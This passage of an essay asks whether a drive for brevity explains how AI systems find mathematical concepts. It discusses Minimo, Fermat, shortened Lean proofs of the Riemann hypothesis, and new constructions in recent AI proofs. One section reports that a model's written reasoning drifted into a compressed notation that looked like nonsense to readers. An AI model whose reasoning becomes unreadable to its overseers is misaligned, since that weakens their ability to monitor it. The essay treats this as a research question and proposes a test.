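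Minimo, a 2024 system by Gabriel Poesia and colleagues, starts from a set of axioms and no human proofs. It states conjectures, tries to prove them, and trains itself to propose conjectures that it can prove only with difficulty. In propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory, its conjectures became harder and its prover improved. This objective resembles Schmidhuber's reward for compression progress, since both favour material at the edge of what the learner can manage. But it measures difficulty rather than brevity, and Minimo doesn't invent definitions.

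*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (George Tsoukalas and colleagues, 2025) describes Fermat, an environment in which a program can combine existing concepts into new ones, make conjectures and try to prove them. The researchers had a language model write many short programs to score how interesting a concept is, kept the ones that worked best and had the model improve on them. In elementary number theory and finite fields, the evolved programs led to more discoveries than scores written by hand. But the programs were judged by whether they led the system to concepts that people already value. The result supports the idea that a fairly short rule can steer a program towards human mathematics, but it doesn't show that the rule is compression or that a program could get there without a list of human concepts to aim at.

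### Shortening a proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A much larger search for brevity took place in public in November 2026. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. If so, the count of prime numbers stays very close to a smooth formula. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof also covers a family of related functions. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records 175,187 files of Lean, and *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of those files, counts 17,374,215 lines. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

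Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same statements. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, roughly 1/230 the length of the original. Rubinstein reports that it also passed all the checks.

Deleting unused code could not have shortened the proof this much. The Chinese news report *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) describes a volunteer project that removed every piece of code the final theorems don't use. This cut only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. The volunteers also found that the final argument takes up 6.6% of the original. The rest builds tools for it, many of them established theories that Mathlib lacked. Much of the length therefore came from concepts that Mathlib had not yet named. If Mathlib had already contained those theories, the same argument would have taken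 a little over a million lines.

Sernau, whom Jay quotes, gave only an outline of the method, saying he could not reveal much about it. He unrolled definitions to get a long, flat proof, looked for simplifications in it, and rolled it up again. This let him simplify across the boundaries between files. For example, if one file multiplies a quantity by 12 and another divides the result by 12, neither step looks redundant within its own file, but both can be removed once the files are written out together. Proof theorists do something similar when they remove the lemmas from a proof and search for better ones. Sernau can't have unrolled everything, because even single entries in Mathlib expand to more terms than any computer could store.

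He added that some parts needed entirely different arguments. One of these arguments removed the material on Vandiver's conjecture, a question about number systems built from roots of unity.

This is the clearest case of an AI system working towards brevity on serious mathematics. According to Jay, Claude wrote all the Lean code and documentation while people gave direction and advice. Most of what Sernau describes is finding structure, since a complete proof already existed and the task was to describe it more briefly. The names that replaced the old ones may include useful new concepts, but his outline mentions none. The new arguments are closer to building structure, because they shortened the proof partly by taking a route that the original didn't. His outline doesn't give the number of lines each kind of change saved, so it's impossible to tell whether most of the shortening came from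 new ideas or only a little.

An outside programmer had meanwhile covered about 70% of the proof in 35,000 lines, using an OpenAI model on a $100 subscription. If the rest were no harder, the full proof would take about 50,000 lines. Anyone with a capable model could evidently have removed much of the original length easily, so the factor of 230 is weaker evidence of new insight.

Sernau's team also posted a second edition for people to read. It has more structure and explanation, and at about 300,000 lines of code it is four times as long as the shortest version. Rubinstein's guide to the argument, written with the help of three AI systems, grew from 164 pages to 265 in a day. It still only reduces the hypothesis to 13 others, none of which it proves outright. This suggests that brevity does not lead straight to good concepts, since the compact edition does not seem the natural place to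 look for them.

### Where the new constructions came from

Unlike Sernau, Alpöge and Claude were trying to find any proof at all. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the Lean files, locates the difficulty in a single estimate, an upper bound on certain sums over prime powers. The hypothesis follows from that bound by fairly standard analysis. The bound relies on theta lifts, an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another, and on other tools that number theorists already had. The proof is unusual in linking about √x theta lifts in a chain, where x is the length of the sum, so a sum up to a trillion requires about a million lifts.

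The idea came from an analogy with a new method Sergei Stepanov found in the late 1960s for proving a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis for equations over finite number systems. Suppose such an equation has N solutions, and we can build a polynomial of degree d that has a zero repeated m times at each of them. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repetitions, so Nm ≤ d and N is at most d/m. A large m gives a strong bound. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart of a repeated zero, because defining one takes something like differentiation. Alpöge was looking for a substitute, and by his account Claude proposed the length of the chain, with each lift counting as one more repetition.

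Matching theta lifts with repeated zeros looks much like Cohen's use of an analogy with algebra to find forcing. Alpöge and Claude had no existing proof to shorten, and the result was enormous. A defender of compression can say that an analogy is itself a kind of compression, because it lets one pattern of argument cover two subjects, as Kitcher's patterns do. This reasonably describes an analogy, but it explains less about how anyone thinks of such a match.

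The idea also did not come from a machine working by itself. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a *Quanta Magazine* report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with a large collection of results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. In the same report, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio says that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Claude learned that number theory from what people wrote, and they had already shortened and selected its definitions over generations. The model therefore began with the kind of library that DreamCoder had to build for itself.

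The invention is easier to isolate in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which was part of OpenAI's October release. In a unique game, many variables each take a value from a fixed list, and each constraint links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. If all the constraints can hold together, a solution is easy to find by guessing one value and following the links. The theorem concerns games in which a few of the constraints must fail. If the list of values is long enough, no fast algorithm can distinguish games in which 99% of the constraints can hold together from games in which at most 1% can, unless P = NP.

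Proofs in this area encode each value with a lot of repetition, so that a tester who reads only a few positions can catch an inconsistent answer. A standard choice, the long code, records the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about the value. For a value of ten bits there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such questions. The short code keeps only the questions that can be written as polynomials of low degree, which leaves 2⁵⁶ for degree two. A noise test then changes a question slightly and checks that the answer stays the same, which it nearly always does if the encoding is correct.

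The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz worked on the conjecture for years. In messages reproduced in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), she writes that the proof uses "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", which is built recursively and is neither the long code nor the short code. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study that searches OpenAI's proofs for tools other people could use, explains what the construction achieves. In 2018 Boaz Barak, Pravesh Kothari and David Steurer had suggested using polynomials of higher degree, but they could not fit the resulting tests into a complete proof. The new proof keeps the degree at two and changes the noise instead. The altered noise rarely affects an honest answer, and it makes every table of answers simple enough for an existing theorem of Subhash Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra to apply unchanged.

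This is building by any ordinary standard. Specialists had considered the problem for years without trying this construction, and one of them found it alien. It also fits the forward-looking idea of a good definition, because it lets mathematicians use an old theorem where they would otherwise need a new one. Machines trained by prediction can therefore produce new methods, and what remains of the building objection is whether compression explains how they do it. The system was looking for a proof of a given statement, and nothing indicates that its search favoured shorter descriptions. Moshkovitz found the paper nearly impossible to read without AI help, and she still thinks there may be a proof that uses a more natural code.

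David Turturean of the company Physical Superintelligence, whose system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in the same season, describes one such search. The conjecture says, roughly, that if a polynomial of low degree always lies between 0 and 1 on strings of bits, and varies noticeably, then some single bit has a noticeable influence on it. Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, explains that copies of an Anthropic model searched for existing ideas, proposed new ones, combined and tested them, and supervised one another. Compression may play a part in several of those activities, most obviously in what the model had learned before the search began. But proposing and testing decide whether an idea survives, and the test was whether the idea helped to prove the theorem.

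These proofs are also too recent for anyone to know which of their constructions will become concepts. Gangloff found that definitions become established through later use. Forcing became a concept when other mathematicians applied it to other questions, but theta chains and the new code are only weeks old. *What the Machine Invented* tries to speed this up by picking out reusable tools from the proofs, but people, or other programs, are still choosing what deserves a name.

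### A notation for one game

In one reported case, pressure for brevity may have shaped a model's reasoning. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026, writes out its reasoning before it acts. Some of what it wrote while playing a game looked like nonsense, but on closer reading it seemed to follow a compact notation for the game's objects and legal moves. A plausible explanation is that training had limited how much the model could write, so it did better when it fitted more into less space.

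If that is right, the case resembles library learning without a separate step for choosing names. However, this is only an interpretation of some odd text, and the explanation is a guess about training. It is also unclear whether the model found a new concept, as Kepler did, or only a shorthand, like the stenographer's. Replacing "move the red piece left" with two letters would save space without adding any understanding of the game, but using a single symbol for several positions because they all call for the same reply would introduce a new concept, at least for the model. Researchers could test this by translating the notation back into English, giving the model enough room for the longer text, and checking whether it still played as well.

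### Criteria for a discoverer

Barkeshli and colleagues offer ten criteria for a system that discovers mathematics by itself. It must work in an open-ended language and produce proofs that others can check. It should recognise when a theorem is new, meaning hard to prove from its existing knowledge, and propose both theorems and definitions. It must select a few of these as discoveries, explain why it chose them, and turn them into a programme of research. Independent tests should confirm its choices. It should also be able to add its discoveries to its knowledge and keep making new ones without limit.

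Compression appears in this list only as one possible reason for a choice, and Barkeshli and colleagues would accept others. The table applies five of the criteria to three of the systems.

| | DreamCoder | Minimo | Claude, on the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces checkable proofs | no, it tests programs on examples | yes | yes |
| Proposes definitions | yes | no | yes, as parts of one proof |
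| Chooses what to investigate | no, people set the tasks | yes | no, the question dates from 1859 |
| Reason for keeping a result | it shortens other programs | it is hard but provable | it helps to complete the proof |
| Builds on its own results | yes, while the tasks last | yes, within three sets of axioms | yes, within one project |

No column meets all five. DreamCoder is the only one of the three that keeps a concept because it compresses, and its concepts are elementary. Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis went far beyond elementary concepts, but people supplied the goal, and brevity had no known role in the search. The argument against the building objection therefore needs small programs to show that a reward for brevity can produce useful concepts, and large ones to show that machines can produce concepts that experts had missed.

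Testing whether a search for compression can produce useful new concepts in mathematics would take an experiment like the ones on DreamCoder, but with a far stronger system. Researchers could start two copies of the system from the same axioms, with no human library, and let both pose and prove theorems. The first copy would keep the definitions that most shorten its proofs. The second would keep an equal number chosen in another way, such as those that appear in its hardest theorems. After the same amount of computing time, researchers would test both on new problems. If the first copy solved more of them, and did so using concepts absent from its starting language, the reward for compression would explain its advantage. If the two did equally well, the benefit would come from having named concepts at all, and how the system chose them would matter much less.
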